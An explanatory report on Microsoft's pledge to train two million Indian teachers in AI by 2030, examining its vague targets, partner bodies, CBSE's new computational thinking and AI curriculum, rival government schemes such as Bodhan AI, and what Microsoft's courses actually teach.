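# Microsoft's plan to train two million Indian teachers in AI by 2030

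## What did Microsoft announce, and who is involved?

Microsoft Elevate for Educators is a programme that trains teachers to use artificial intelligence (AI) and to teach about it. It is part of Microsoft Elevate, a worldwide effort that the company announced in July 2025 to bring AI training and technology to schools, colleges and nonprofits. Microsoft launched the teachers' programme worldwide in January 2026 and in India a month later, before any other country in Asia. It aims to train two million teachers in India (20 lakh in Indian newspapers) by 2030. Microsoft announced the programme at a government school in Delhi and plans to extend it to all 75 of the city's CM SHRI schools, which are government schools chosen for upgrading.

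The target is large because India's school system is large. In its launch release of 20 February, Microsoft (2026) said India has over 200 million students and nearly 10 million educators. The country has roughly 1.5 million schools, from village primaries with a single teacher to expensive private schools in the cities.

### The launch figures

Microsoft announced the programme in a blog post, *We need to act with urgency to address the growing AI divide*, by its president, Brad Smith, and its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton. A press release followed three days later. The two texts give the same numbers, but it is less clear what those numbers count.

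| Figure | In the release | In the blog post |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | Teachers to "skill" by 2030; also the size of a planned community of educators | Teachers whose "capacity" the programme will strengthen |
| 200,000 | Schools and other educational institutions to "reach" by 2030 | "More than" 200,000 schools, vocational institutes and higher education settings |
| 25,000 | Institutions that will gain "AI readiness" | Institutions to equip with "inclusive AI infrastructure" |
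| 8 million | Students who will get "equitable AI opportunities" | The same |
| 75 | CM SHRI schools in Delhi that will adopt the programme | No mention |

The meaning of the two million target depends largely on the verb "skill", which Microsoft does not define. It specifies no minimum number of hours and no test. It plans new credentials for educators (certificates for completing a course or showing a skill), but does not link them to the target. Teachers who only attended an hour-long webinar could therefore count alongside those who passed an assessed course.

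Microsoft has been more exact about its teacher training in the Philippines. The company and the education department are training and credentialing 2,000 teachers in AI literacy there, in a program that runs until May 2027, according to Gadgets Magazine's *2,000 FILIPINO TEACHERS WILL EARN AI LITERACY CREDENTIALS FROM MICROSOFT AND DEPED* (2026). AI literacy here means knowing what AI systems do, where they fail and how to use them with judgement. The target is a thousandth the size of the Indian one, but an outsider could check it by counting certificates.

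"Reach" is even looser, since a school might count once one staff member has taken a course or once someone has sent it a link. The body of the release says the 200,000 include other educational institutions, although one of the summary lines at the top suggests they are all schools. If vocational institutes and colleges are included, some of the two million "teachers" must be workshop instructors and college lecturers.

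It is less clear what help the 25,000 institutions will get, because the two descriptions differ. In the release, Microsoft lists AI Ambassadors, Educator Academies, AI Productivity Labs and Centers of Excellence, which sound like people and training rooms. Smith and Crampton write "infrastructure", which suggests equipment or connections. A college might qualify by having one lecturer with the title of ambassador or by having a new computer laboratory, although these differ greatly in cost and in what they achieve.

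The eight million students amount to only four per teacher, so they cannot be all the pupils that two million trained teachers would teach. They may be students Microsoft expects to take their own AI courses through its partners, but the company does not explain the figure.

The Delhi figure is the most concrete of the five, since anyone can list the schools, but Microsoft gave no date for it. The company wrote that it would scale the programme across all 75 schools. TelecomLive's *Microsoft launches AI teacher training program in India, targets 2 million educators* reported adoption by all 75 "from the start", which is more than Microsoft promised.

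Sources also differ on the launch date. Microsoft's press release, dated Friday 20 February, says the company announced the programme "today" at the CM SHRI school on Pandara Road in New Delhi. TelecomLive reported that Smith made the announcement at the school on Thursday. Lokmat Times' *AI will play key role in shaping economic balance* (2026) places him in the city that day, 19 February, speaking at the India AI Impact Summit, a large international meeting on AI. Most likely, the school event took place on Thursday and the press release followed on Friday, though this rests on one trade report. Microsoft had already announced the programme earlier that week. The list of posts on its blog dates the Smith and Crampton piece to 17 February, and *Microsoft to invest $50 billion to help bring AI to Global South*, by the news agency IANS, reported it in India on Wednesday the 18th.

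### How the pledge grew

Training two million teachers is part of Microsoft's larger promise to give 20 million people in India AI skills by 2030. The company arrived at the 20 million figure in three steps over less than two years.

It began on 7 February 2024 in Mumbai, where the chief executive, Satya Nadella, promised AI skills for two million people by 2025. Microsoft (2024) called the initiative ADVANTA(I)GE India and, unusually, broke the number down:

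- 750,000 learners whom nonprofits would train
- 500,000 students and job seekers at rural vocational centres
- 400,000 pupils in remote and tribal schools
- 250,000 government officers
- 100,000 young women in colleges in smaller cities, who would get in-depth technical training

These groups add up to exactly two million but differ widely. The 400,000 school pupils were a fifth of the people Microsoft undertook to "equip with AI skills", but for them it promised only to "raise awareness" of responsible AI use and of careers that involve AI. This is the best available clue to how broadly Microsoft may use the word "skill" in 2026, though it isn't conclusive, since the teacher programme has its own design.

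Microsoft (2025) raised the pledge to ten million people on 7 January 2025, when it also announced a $3 billion investment in Indian data centres and AI. IndBiz's *Microsoft announces US$3 billion AI and cloud investment in India* (2025), on an Indian government site, repeated the goal of ten million by 2030. People Matters' *Microsoft to invest $3 billion in India, train 10 million people* gives the figure as "10 million more", on top of the 2.4 million people Microsoft had already trained under the first pledge. By its own count, the company had passed its first target early. Of the 2.4 million, 65% were women and 74% came from smaller cities.

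In December 2025, after Nadella met Prime Minister Narendra Modi, Microsoft doubled its 2030 training goal from 10 million people to 20 million. It reported training 5.6 million people since January, which it presented as progress towards the original goal. They presumably count towards the new goal too, since Microsoft described it as a doubling of the old one, but the company did not say so explicitly.

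Microsoft has not published a breakdown of what the 5.6 million people learned, but their training may have varied widely. *Micro-degree, macro impact*, a Microsoft feature article from November 2025, describes a one-year course called AI Programming Assistant, with 1,600 hours of programming, data science and related subjects. A little over 350 students had taken it, at 33 government training institutes. The course is serious vocational education, but it accounts for well under one in ten thousand of the 5.6 million people mentioned in the same article.

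Microsoft has separate goals for India and the world that are easy to confuse because both involve 20 million people. When it started Microsoft Elevate in July 2025, it promised to help 20 million people around the world earn AI credentials by 2028. The Indian goal has a later deadline and looser wording. Microsoft will "equip" people with essential skills, but nobody has to earn a credential. Smith and Crampton give both goals in neighbouring sentences and link the teacher programme to the Indian one.

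### Who controls Indian schools

Whether a company can train two million Indian teachers depends a good deal on their employers, which are mostly state governments and private schools. Education is on the constitution's "concurrent" list, so both the national parliament and the state legislatures may pass laws on it. In practice the national government sets broad policy, most recently in the National Education Policy of 2020 (NEP 2020), pays for particular schemes and runs some schools. The states run most government schools. They hire, pay and post the teachers, and most have their own examination boards and textbooks. Private schools hire their own staff but must meet the requirements of the state and of whichever board examines their pupils.

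Microsoft named five national bodies as partners, and none of them commands this whole system.

Of the organizations involved, the Central Board of Secondary Education (CBSE) has the most direct authority over schools. It sets the examinations that pupils take at the end of classes 10 and 12, and it makes rules for its affiliated schools, including on teacher training. But it has only around 30,000 affiliated schools, and most Indian schools come under state boards. The National Council of Educational Research and Training (NCERT) writes the national curriculum and textbooks and trains teachers. It has wide influence but little formal power, since states may adopt its books, adapt them or write their own.

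The other three deal mainly with education after or alongside school. The All India Council for Technical Education (AICTE) approves engineering, management and other technical colleges and sets their standards. The National Council for Vocational Education and Training (NCVET) regulates vocational qualifications by recognising the organisations that award and assess them. The Directorate General of Training (DGT), part of the ministry for skills, oversees the industrial training institutes, where young people learn trades. Microsoft says there are over 15,000 of these and other vocational training institutions. Of the partners, the DGT already works most closely with Microsoft, because the two jointly provide the 1,600-hour course.

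Microsoft presented the programme in a school and spoke of the world's largest classroom, but it has more national partners for colleges and vocational training than for schools. For government schools, the decisive partners are the "state education and skilling departments", which employ the teachers and which Microsoft did not name individually. Without their cooperation, CBSE and NCERT could offer courses to most of the workforce but could not make anyone attend.

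### What the partners have put on paper

Microsoft published no agreement or budget with the launch. The release quoted Smith and Puneet Chandok, Microsoft's president for India and South Asia, but nobody from any partner. In 2024, by contrast, Microsoft quoted a statement of support for the two-million pledge from Trishaljit Sethi, the head of the DGT. It is unclear whether the five national bodies have since signed anything for the teacher programme.

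Several documents and deals that might seem to be evidence of such an agreement concern something else. NCERT's website has undated teacher-training slides that feature Shiksha copilot, an AI lesson-planning assistant that Microsoft's researchers developed with Indian teachers. The slides show that NCERT's trainers know Microsoft's tools, but not that there is a partnership to train two million people. The state of Karnataka signed a memorandum of understanding on Shiksha copilot, as Deccan Herald's *AI to train govt school teachers to improve learning outcomes* describes. The other parties were Microsoft's Indian research laboratory and a nonprofit, the Shikshana Foundation, and the arrangement predates the programme.

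Other states have made agreements with Google. Maharashtra's school education department signed a letter of intent under which Google will train over four lakh teachers in government and state-aided schools over 18 months, at no cost to the state, according to Free Press Journal's *Maharashtra Signs Pact With Google To Train Over 4 Lakh Teachers* (2026). A letter of intent is a weak sort of contract, but this one specifies the state, the number of teachers, the period and who pays. Microsoft's release doesn't give that much detail for any state. Bihar's chief minister listed Microsoft among the companies with which the state would build an AI "ecosystem", but the agreement to train teachers that he announced in September was with Google, according to Free Press Journal's *Bihar Finalises Google MoU To Train Teachers In AI* (2026).

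The only available account of the partnerships with CBSE and NCERT is Microsoft's, and it leaves out what each body has agreed to do, by when and with whose money. The partnerships may still involve real work. Government bodies in India often cooperate with companies for years under short memoranda that they never publish, and the DGT's course with Microsoft has graduates.

### The 75 Delhi schools

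Delhi is a union territory with an elected government, and its Directorate of Education runs roughly a thousand schools. The government chose 75 of these, called the CM SHRI schools, to become models for the rest. "CM" stands for chief minister, and the name copies PM (prime minister) SHRI, an earlier national scheme for model schools.

CM SHRI schools differ from ordinary Delhi government schools in their intake, funding and outside help. Ordinary schools mostly take children who live nearby, but for the 2025–26 school year the directorate filled places in classes 6 to 8 of the CM SHRI schools through an entrance test.

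In June 2026, four months after Microsoft's launch, a finance committee under the chief minister, Rekha Gupta, approved 265 crore rupees (2.65 billion, or about 30 million US dollars) for the 75 buildings. Much of the work listed in The Pioneer's *Govt to upgrade infra of 75 CM Shri schools* (2026) is plain repair: waterproofing, toilets, drains, boundary walls, and new gates with the CM SHRI logo. Some of it is for computing, such as new wiring, network points and air conditioning for the computer laboratories. The government's showcase schools still needed wiring, so other schools may lack such basics too. Ordinary schools also get equipment, though. Gupta opened 101 computer laboratories in Delhi's government schools on one day, according to Punjab Kesari's *Chief Minister Rekha Gupta has expanded Delhi’s Education System*.

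The Tribune's *Delhi govt partners with four institutions for AI robotics training* describes three-year agreements between the directorate and four higher education institutions, including Delhi Technological University. The agreements provide students and teachers with mentoring, laboratory access and help with the curriculum from June 2026. A hundred CM SHRI pupils had just finished a three-week robotics camp.

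All this makes the programme easier to run in the 75 schools but its effects harder to measure. If their teachers grow more confident with AI, or their pupils' marks rise, the cause might be Microsoft's training, the universities, the renovated laboratories or the entrance test. Good results there would also be weak evidence that the training would work in a village school in Bihar.

Researchers avoid this kind of difficulty with a randomised trial, in which they choose at random which teachers or schools receive the training and later compare them with the rest. Because only chance separated the two groups at the start, a gap too large to be explained by luck is the effect of the training. Researchers usually express the gap in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average, so that they can compare tests with different scales. If scores follow a bell curve,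 a gain of 0.2 standard deviations moves a pupil from the middle of the group to ahead of about 58% of it.

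## Why does India want teachers trained in AI now?

The most immediate reason is a new curriculum. On 1 April 2026, about six weeks after Microsoft's launch, the education minister, Dharmendra Pradhan, introduced CBSE courses in computational thinking and AI for Classes 3 to 8, roughly ages 8 to 14. Computational thinking means solving problems by breaking them into steps and finding patterns, with or without a computer. The courses were for the 2026–27 school year, which was just beginning, so teachers had to learn the material quickly. Ministers also hope that AI will take over some of teachers' planning and marking. That is a separate goal that requires different training, though announcements often don't distinguish between the two.

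### What the curriculum asks for

CBSE traces the curriculum to NEP 2020. Its presentation to schools, *Computational Thinking & Artificial Intelligence* (2026), cites paragraph 4.25 of the policy as a call for India to pioneer AI, machine learning, coding and computational thinking by building them into school education. This is a generous reading, because the paragraph is mostly about mathematics and computational thinking, to be taught from the earliest years through puzzles and games, with coding from Class 6. The paragraph before it lists AI among several modern subjects for schools to introduce "at relevant stages". The policy therefore supports puzzles in Class 3 fairly directly, but it doesn't specify when children should start learning AI.

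CBSE chose Class 6. The hours in the table are suggestions, which schools can adjust.

| | Classes 3–5 | Classes 6–8 |
|---|---|---|
| Computational thinking, hours a year | 50 | 40 |
| AI, hours a year | None | 20 |
| Projects, hours a year | None | 40, for two projects |
| Who teaches it | Teachers of mathematics and The World Around Us (environmental and social studies) | Subject teachers for computational thinking; computer teachers for AI and projects |

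Over the six years this adds up to 450 hours, of which 60 (13%) are lessons on AI. CBSE summarises the first three years as "CT only — no AI yet", where CT means computational thinking, so headlines saying that AI lessons start in Class 3 are misleading.

In a Class 3 exercise, pupils trace a path across a map of a fair. In a puzzle that CBSE uses to explain the idea to teachers, the solver builds the largest four-digit number from a grid, taking only one digit from each row and column. The grid has two 9s to start with, and choosing the wrong one blocks the digits needed later. The handbooks follow the chapters of the mathematics textbook, so a teacher can add such questions to an ordinary lesson.

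Pupils start learning about AI in Class 6 with an analogy. A pile of notebooks with names on them is like labelled data, because the teacher knows whose each one is. If the names are missing, she has to sort the notebooks by handwriting, which is like a system grouping unlabelled data. Pupils then decide which kind of learning is being used in examples such as a shop grouping its customers by their habits. The full syllabus, CBSE's *Computational Thinking and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), adds prediction, image recognition and language processing in Class 7. One Class 7 project is to plan a week's meals using data on nutrition and on what people like to eat. In Class 8, pupils learn how an AI project runs from start to finish and look for bias in data. At least five of the twenty hours each year go to ethics, privacy and safety.

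CBSE describes the curriculum as "largely unplugged", meaning pupils mostly use paper, puzzles and discussion, but it gives no figure. Computational thinking takes up 270 of the 450 hours, or 60%, and nearly all of it can be taught without a computer. How the rest is taught depends on the school. Pupils can chart rainfall by hand, but they need a device to try out image classifiers and chatbots, as the syllabus expects in Class 8. CBSE also lists file management and Scratch, a simple programming language made of blocks, among the skills for Classes 3 to 5, and a primary school with no computers would have to skip them.

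The last line of the table matters most for teacher training. Teachers of Classes 3 to 5 can deliver this curriculum without knowing anything about AI, but they need to be good at running puzzle lessons in which children try, fail and explain their thinking. *Students’ and Teachers’ Resource books for course on Computational Thinking* (2026), a CBSE circular to principals, instructs teachers to guide pupils with prompts instead of giving them solutions. For classes used to copying worked answers from the board, that may be a bigger change than anything to do with AI.

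### What schools had by late 2026

It is unclear how binding the curriculum is. In its launch circular, CBSE (2026) only "advised" schools to take the necessary steps, but eight days later the board wrote of a "unified national curriculum" that mandates AI, ethics and unplugged learning. "National" is an overstatement for now. The curriculum is mostly for CBSE schools, as *CBSE AI Curriculum for Classes 3-8* (Chettri, 2026) explains, and those are about 2% of the schools in India. At the launch, Pradhan urged NCERT to work with its state counterparts, the State Councils of Educational Research and Training (SCERTs), to publish the curriculum in other Indian languages.

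CBSE had the student and teacher handbooks on its website by 9 April, but at the end of that month it still listed the projects and their marking guides as "coming soon". Projects take up 40 of the 100 hours in Classes 6 to 8. On 12 May the ministry's secretary for school education, Sanjay Kumar, said that teachers would train over the summer break and start teaching the subjects when schools reopened, according to News On AIR's *NCERT & CBSE jointly introduced computational thinking and AI curriculum* (2026).

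The training on offer was short. NDTV's *CBSE introduces AI curriculum for Classes 3 to 8* (2026) reported that CBSE had made computational thinking and AI its training theme for the year. The board planned one-day workshops, which count as six hours of professional development, and half-day expert talks, which count as three. Teachers could also watch videos on a government television channel. In August, CBSE and IIT Gandhinagar, a national technology institute, announced eight online programmes that explain machine learning with matchboxes and other everyday objects, according to India Education Diary's *CBSE and IIT Gandhinagar Launch New Season of 3030 Eklavya* (2026).

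Older pupils waited longer for new AI material. CBSE dropped its existing AI courses for Class 9 from the start of the school year and said NCERT would supply new modules for Classes 9 to 12. NCERT released one on 23 October, more than halfway through the school year. It takes 20 hours and assumes no earlier knowledge of AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Hands-On Learning* (2026). Mehta's *NCERT Introduces 20-Hour AI Module For Classes 9 To 12* (2026) lists topics including machine learning, deepfakes, misinformation and data privacy. Schools can run the activities with or without devices, according to The New Indian Express' *NCERT introduces module on Computational Thinking and Artificial Intelligence for grades 9-12* (2026).

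By November, a CBSE teacher of any class from 3 to 12 could download teaching material, which is quick for a school system of this size. We can't tell from this how many teachers had opened the handbooks, or how many classes had spent close to 50 or 100 hours on them.

### Is Class 3 too early?

Ministers' main argument for starting early is the pace of change. At the launch, Jayant Chaudhary, the junior education minister, said that AI was already reshaping how people create knowledge and make decisions, so children should become "thoughtful creators" rather than passive users (Ministry of Education, *Union Education Minister launches CBSE’s new curriculum on Computational Thinking*, 2026). CBSE adds that pupils already use AI through YouTube recommendations, voice assistants and tools that write homework, but have little idea how it works. It also points to other countries. The United Arab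 Emirates, for example, made AI a compulsory subject in government schools from 2025–26.

The educational argument comes from the ten-member committee that wrote the curriculum. Karthik Raman, a professor of data science and AI at IIT Madras, headed the committee, and its members included Arun Naik, who works on mathematics education at Azim Premji University. The committee believes that breaking up problems, spotting patterns and designing procedures are the same kinds of reasoning that power AI systems, so children who practise them early will understand AI better later.

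These arguments are less consistent than they seem. Three years of puzzles about symmetry and number patterns will do little for eight-year-olds who talk to voice assistants without understanding them. A child's reasoning also resembles a machine's only loosely. A chatbot learns to compose answers from an enormous number of examples, not from steps that someone wrote out, and being good at step-by-step procedures may make that harder for a child to grasp.

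American computer scientists disagreed about computational thinking before India introduced its curriculum. Jeannette Wing made the idea popular in 2006, when she argued that every child should learn it alongside reading, writing and arithmetic. Peter Denning objected in 2017 that its supporters defined it vaguely and had not shown that it benefits everyone. Neither was writing about India, but CBSE takes Wing's side. It expects the puzzles to strengthen reasoning in science, languages and everyday life, the kind of benefit Denning thought unproven.

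A more practical objection is that many children still lack basic reading skills. In 2024 the ASER survey, which the Indian nonprofit Pratham runs in rural areas, found that only about a quarter of children in Class 3 could read a text meant for Class 2. For the rest, a puzzle with three written clues is mainly a test of reading. Pupils in CBSE's schools, many of which are private and in towns, probably read better than this. The objection would matter much more if the states adopted the curriculum, as Pradhan wants.

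CBSE tells teachers that the new work fits into existing periods and adds no load, but 50 hours a year is more than an hour a week. Replacing dull exercises with puzzles on the same topic would take little extra time and may help pupils, but teachers who add the puzzles on top of existing exercises will have to cut something else.

Karnataka is considering a later start. In October its chief minister, D. K. Shivakumar, asked officials to work with private companies to extend AI training in government schools to Class 6, according to Hindustan Times' *CM* (2026). CBSE also starts AI itself in Class 6, so the two are closer than they appear in headlines. In Class 3, CBSE adds a set of reasoning puzzles, which seem worth trying where children can read them but are a poor argument for training primary teachers in AI.

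### Teaching about AI and teaching with it

Pradhan's slogan for the policy is "AI for Education, AI in Education". It is hard to tell from the wording how the two halves differ, but in practice a teacher might have two quite different tasks.

One purpose of training teachers in AI is to prepare them to teach children about it. A computer teacher explaining bias to Class 7 has to know how a system learns from data and why lopsided data leads to unfair results. She can teach this with a blackboard and may never open a chatbot. The other purpose is to help teachers use AI to plan lessons, write worksheets, translate them or mark answers. For this, they need a device, a connection, a tool that works in their language and enough knowledge of the subject to catch the tool's mistakes. A history teacher can use AI this way every day without teaching the class about it.

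Using AI to prepare lessons and teaching pupils about AI require somewhat overlapping skills. A teacher who has seen a chatbot invent a date, for example, will be better at warning pupils about it. But a course in one does not fully teach the other, and the two are easily merged. *Rajasthan Govt Rolls Out AI Education In Schools* (Godha, 2026) describes a single training scheme that covers both, along with cybersecurity and online safety. It reports that the state's teachers are learning to make lesson plans and tests with AI, while pupils are to learn how AI works, where it fails and how to check what it produces.

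India needs to train far fewer teachers to teach about AI than to use it in their own work. Under CBSE's plan, computer teachers teach about AI in Classes 6 to 8. If each of the board's roughly 30,000 schools had three of them, that would be 90,000 people, far short of a million. The curriculum is the reason for the hurry, and the number would grow if the states adopted it. For now, though, the very large targets make sense only if ministers and companies want teachers of every subject to use AI in their own work, in the hope of saving them time.

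### The government's own training

The national government has its own scheme, called AI Literacy for Teachers. Pradhan announced it on 5 May 2026, less than three months after Microsoft's launch, with a target of over one million teachers by 2027, half of Microsoft's number in a much shorter time. Bodhan AI, a centre for AI in education at IIT Madras, runs it. The scheme aims to reduce teachers' workload by building AI into lesson planning, content, assessment and feedback to pupils, according to The Tribune's *India launches AI literacy programme to train 10 lakh teachers by 2027*. Bodhan AI also plans to offer automatic marking of handwritten answers and AI tutors for pupils, according to Shukla (2026), *IIT Madras’ Bodhan AI to help train 1 million school teachers*. Although the scheme is called "AI Literacy", nearly all of these plans are about using AI, and very little is about explaining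 it to children.

The scheme was due to open to a first public group on 5 September, Teachers' Day in India, after initial pilots, but in mid-November it was still a pilot. Amar Ujala's *अब घर बैठे शिक्षक भी एआई में होंगे दक्ष* (2026), a Hindi newspaper report from 18 November, describes a pilot in six states, including Uttar Pradesh, with training in 12 languages. In one month, 200 master trainers (people who learn a course in order to teach it to other teachers) had trained about 4,000 teachers, or 0.4% of a million. Offering 12 languages is a real strength in a country where many teachers do not work in English.

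Assam's state school agency is about to train 20,000 more teachers with Bodhan AI, in two groups of 10,000, according to The Sentinel's *Assam to Train 20,000 Teachers in AI Literacy with IIT Madras Partnership* (2026). The first group has from 23 November to 6 December to finish a self-paced course on DIKSHA, the government's online platform for school materials and teacher training. The second group starts live online classes on 1 December.

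Each teacher would probably attend only one session of the live course, although the agency calls it a ten-day programme. The course has 20 sessions with 500 teachers in each, which comes to exactly 10,000 places. A session lasts three and a half hours, of which two and a quarter are core training. A trainer probably could not look at anyone's lesson plan in a class of 500. However, the agency has told district officers to make sure that teachers register and finish, which Microsoft cannot do.

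Rajasthan had the largest state scheme under way by the summer. In July its education department began training about 100,000 government teachers in ten districts, as a pilot for the rest of the state. Shweta Fagadia, who directs the state's training council, said that AI can improve teaching and save time, and that the teacher's role remains paramount.

Other states have partnered with the Kotak Education Foundation. In July, Maharashtra and the foundation launched a course called AI Saathi for Educators (*saathi* means companion), according to Odisha Diary's *SCERT Maharashtra and Kotak Education Foundation Announce ‘AI Saathi for Educators’* (2026). In October, Uttarakhand agreed to develop online courses with the foundation, according to Hindustan Times' *SCERT Uttarakhand and Kotak Education Foundation collaborate to build AI literacy* (2026).

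NCERT runs India's general system for training serving teachers, the National Initiative for School Heads' and Teachers' Holistic Advancement (NISHTHA). The government started it in 2019 with face-to-face courses and moved it onto DIKSHA during the pandemic. NCERT designs the courses, and the state councils help deliver them. If AI training is to become a normal part of a teacher's career rather than a one-off campaign, NISHTHA is the natural place for it.

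NCERT is currently using NISHTHA to prepare teachers for revised textbooks. It has rewritten the books for Classes 1 to 9 and expects to finish those for Class 10 by December. Teachers have to learn the new books on top of everything else. From 2 to 6 November, NCERT trained more than 100 master trainers under the name "Reimagined NISHTHA" (Lalitha, 2026, *NCERT trains 100-plus master trainers to prepare teachers for revised textbooks*). The listed topics included digital education, game-based learning and inclusive education, but not AI. An NCERT official said this was the first time the council had created its own master trainers.

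NCERT's AI courses for teachers come from its educational technology institute, CIET. One of them, described in CIET-NCERT's *Empowering Teachers with AI, Phase-III*, consisted of five 45-minute talks on YouTube in January 2026, less than four hours of teaching in total. To get a certificate, teachers had to watch the videos on DIKSHA and score 70% on a test, which they could attempt three times. In the same week, CIET ran a separate series of five one-hour sessions, described in CIET-NCERT's *Leveraging AI for Transforming School Education* (2026). One series was at lunchtime and the other at four o'clock, so teachers could have attended both.

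IIT Madras has also offered schoolteachers longer free online courses, of 25 to 45 hours, since September 2025, including AI for Educators, according to its *'AI for All' 2.0* (2025). Careers360's *IIT Madras Pravartak, SWAYAM Plus launch free AI training programme* describes another free course, run by a foundation at the same institute for rural teachers, with eight modules and a supervised multiple-choice exam. The study time behind a teacher's AI certificate may therefore range from about four hours to forty.

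### Partner, rival or duplicate?

Microsoft is nominally a partner in this effort, because it names CBSE and NCERT among the bodies it works with. But the ministry that oversees both is backing Bodhan AI, which has much closer ties to the curriculum. Raman and S. Neethi, two members of the committee that wrote the curriculum, belong to Bodhan AI's leadership, and IIT Madras helped write NCERT's module for the older classes. The announced collaborators in AI Literacy for Teachers are the ministry, two networks of central government schools and the states, "among others". Microsoft has not been named as a collaborator, though it may be one of the others.

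The rivalry is clearest in the choice of tools. Microsoft has an obvious interest in teachers using Copilot, its AI assistant, which writes text, slides and quizzes on request. Pradhan wants India's approach to be "sovereign in capability", which suggests technology that does not depend on foreign companies. In September, Bodhan AI and AI4Bharat, a research group at IIT Madras, released four open AI models for education and a Teacher Assistant Bot, according to India Education Diary's *Bodhan AI and AI4Bharat Launch Four Open AI Models* (2026). CBSE ties its curriculum to no platform and recommends free and open-source tools first, so a teacher could follow the whole official path without using a Microsoft product.

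To a teacher who wants help with lesson plans, though, the two programmes probably look like duplicates. Some duplication is fine, because India has more than enough teachers for both, and a teacher who finds the first course useless can try the other. It becomes wasteful if the same willing teachers in well-connected schools take every course while most of their colleagues take none.

Overlap between the programmes would also distort the totals. Assam's 20,000 teachers are training with Bodhan AI, so they presumably count towards both the national million and the state's own total, and adding the two would count them twice. If one of them later takes a Microsoft course, she could count towards Microsoft's two million too. Google, the Kotak foundation, Bodhan AI and Microsoft could all count the same teacher in Maharashtra.

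Assam's course and NCERT's both issue certificates through DIKSHA, so the government could in principle count people rather than certificates, at least for courses on that platform. It could include Microsoft's trainees only if the company shared its records or put its courses on DIKSHA.

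## What are the teachers taught?

Microsoft launched the Indian programme without publishing a syllabus. Its worldwide courses, and slides that one of its trainers used with Indian teachers, suggest that teachers mostly learn to prepare lessons with Copilot. They are also told to check its output, though the courses cover this at much greater length than the slides do. Neither the courses nor the slides prepare primary teachers to run the computational thinking puzzles that CBSE wants in Classes 3 to 5.

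### Credentials, community and capacity

In its Indian press release, Microsoft divided the programme into credentials, community and capacity. Much of the credentials and community parts already exists worldwide, and an Indian teacher with an internet connection could use it today. The Indian versions were all still plans at the launch.

| Pillar | Available worldwide by mid-2026 | Planned for India |
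|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Free online courses and an AI literacy credential | New credentials for teachers in schools, polytechnics, vocational institutions and higher education |
| Community | An online network with levels, badges, webinars and newsletters | A community of two million educators |
| Capacity | Toolkits, events and a list of training partners | AI Ambassadors, plus academies, productivity labs and centres of excellence, in 25,000 institutions |

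Microsoft said it would develop the Indian credentials with "institutions of national importance". Parliament gives this legal status to bodies such as the IITs, but Microsoft did not name any institutions. Its plan for South Korea, which joined later, is more specific. Microsoft's *In the Age of AI, Focusing More on the Essence of Education* explains that Seoul National University has adapted the worldwide course to Korean schools and will issue certificates jointly with the company. The version for schoolteachers was due to open in September 2026. An Indian credential might work similarly, with an IIT or NCERT in the university's place.

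To join Microsoft's AI community for educators, teachers must complete either an AI course or a more general one on Microsoft Learn, the company's free training website, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Offers AI Community for Educators with 'Elevate' Program* (2026). Teachers start as Explorers and can rise to Expert and then Fellow, while schools go from Pathfinder to Showcase to Beacon. Teachers can become Explorers at any time but must apply by a deadline to become Experts.

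The network is partly a community of Microsoft users. *Microsoft Joins Other Companies in Trying to Fill AI Training Gap* (Langreo, 2026) reported that several education and technology companies had built such spaces for teachers who use their products, and that Microsoft was the latest. In Korea, Microsoft invited educators "already using Microsoft tools" to apply for the Expert level. The network can still be useful to other teachers, since a good idea for teaching fractions works with any software.

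The planned Indian community of two million teachers would be about 46 times the size of Microsoft's worldwide network. That network had a little over 43,000 members in July 2026, according to Microsoft's *6 key takeaways from ISTE 2026* (2026). The Indian community would need smaller groups to be of much use, because a teacher in rural Odisha probably wants to compare lessons with people who teach the same subject in the same language. Microsoft promised "peer learning" but did not explain how it would organise the groups.

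The capacity pillar is the hardest to picture because Microsoft did not define its terms. An AI Ambassador is presumably a teacher with extra training who helps colleagues. An Educator Academy is presumably a place or a series of courses, and an AI Productivity Lab is presumably a room where teachers can try the tools. In a small school, the ambassador may be the only part of the programme that most teachers meet, so it matters a lot whether this person gets free periods to help colleagues or only the title.

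Microsoft also says the programme "aligns with" DIKSHA and the Skill India Digital Hub, the government's platform for vocational courses. This might mean that teachers will find the courses and get certificates on those platforms, or only that the programme and the platforms have similar aims.

### The worldwide credential

The credential is the most developed part of the worldwide programme. Microsoft made it with ISTE+ASCD, an American association of educators, and offers it for free.

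Microsoft's first announcement of the credential was confusing. In January, the company listed it as part of a programme that was "available today", but a Microsoft brochure said it would start between May and July 2026. Microsoft (2026) had introduced the credential on schedule by 24 June, under the name AI Literacy for Educators.

Microsoft Learn has a collection of courses with the same name. One of them, Microsoft's *Introduction to AI literacy*, requires no earlier knowledge and has five modules:

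- what AI can and can't do, and which decisions a teacher should keep
- how to apply the AI Literacy Framework, an international description of what people should know about AI, to situations in school
- basic AI concepts, techniques and uses in education
- Microsoft's free AI tools
- how to reflect on each use of AI and learn from it

The course teaches teachers to describe AI without treating it as a person. A child who hears that the computer "thinks" or "knows" may trust it too much. Teachers also sort tasks into those that AI can support, those that need close human oversight and those where they shouldn't use AI.

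Another course, Microsoft's *Create and engage with AI*, is more practical. Two of its four modules are about writing good prompts and revising the results. The other two cover Microsoft's Teach, which produces lesson plans, quizzes and marking guides inside the Copilot app, and its Learning Zone, which makes interactive lessons. Three of the nine modules in the two courses are mainly about Microsoft's own tools, as are three of the seven in its *Elevate Educator* course for would-be Experts in AI.

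The ISTE+ASCD modules give teachers a routine for judging AI output. Teachers learn to include the purpose, audience and limits in a prompt, because a specific request produces output that is easier to check. According to Microsoft's summary of the training, they then assess the result for accuracy, fit with the lesson's goals, usefulness, feasibility and inclusiveness, and decide whether to revise it, reject it or verify it first. Microsoft's *Apply responsible AI creation principles in the classroom* adds rules on privacy and on telling others when something was made with the help of AI.

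This is sound advice, and a teacher could apply the same routine outside Copilot, to Bodhan AI's assistant or a worksheet that a colleague found online. The routine's weakness is that accuracy is much harder to judge than the other criteria. Any experienced teacher can see that an activity is too long for one period, but she will notice a factual mistake only if she knows the subject or looks it up.

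In its January and June announcements, Microsoft did not say how many hours the credential takes or whether it requires an exam. *AI Ready. Educator Led*, from the American training organisation NCCE, advertises an "AI Literacy Credential" through an online course of less than an hour or a 60-minute webinar. The badge carries NCCE's name, so it may not be Microsoft's credential, although the address for booking group sessions is a Microsoft short link that seems to abbreviate "Elevate for Educators". An hour is long enough to explain that chatbots make mistakes, but it leaves almost no time to practise finding them. If the Indian credential were similarly short, it would take about a quarter as long as NCERT's shortest certificate course.

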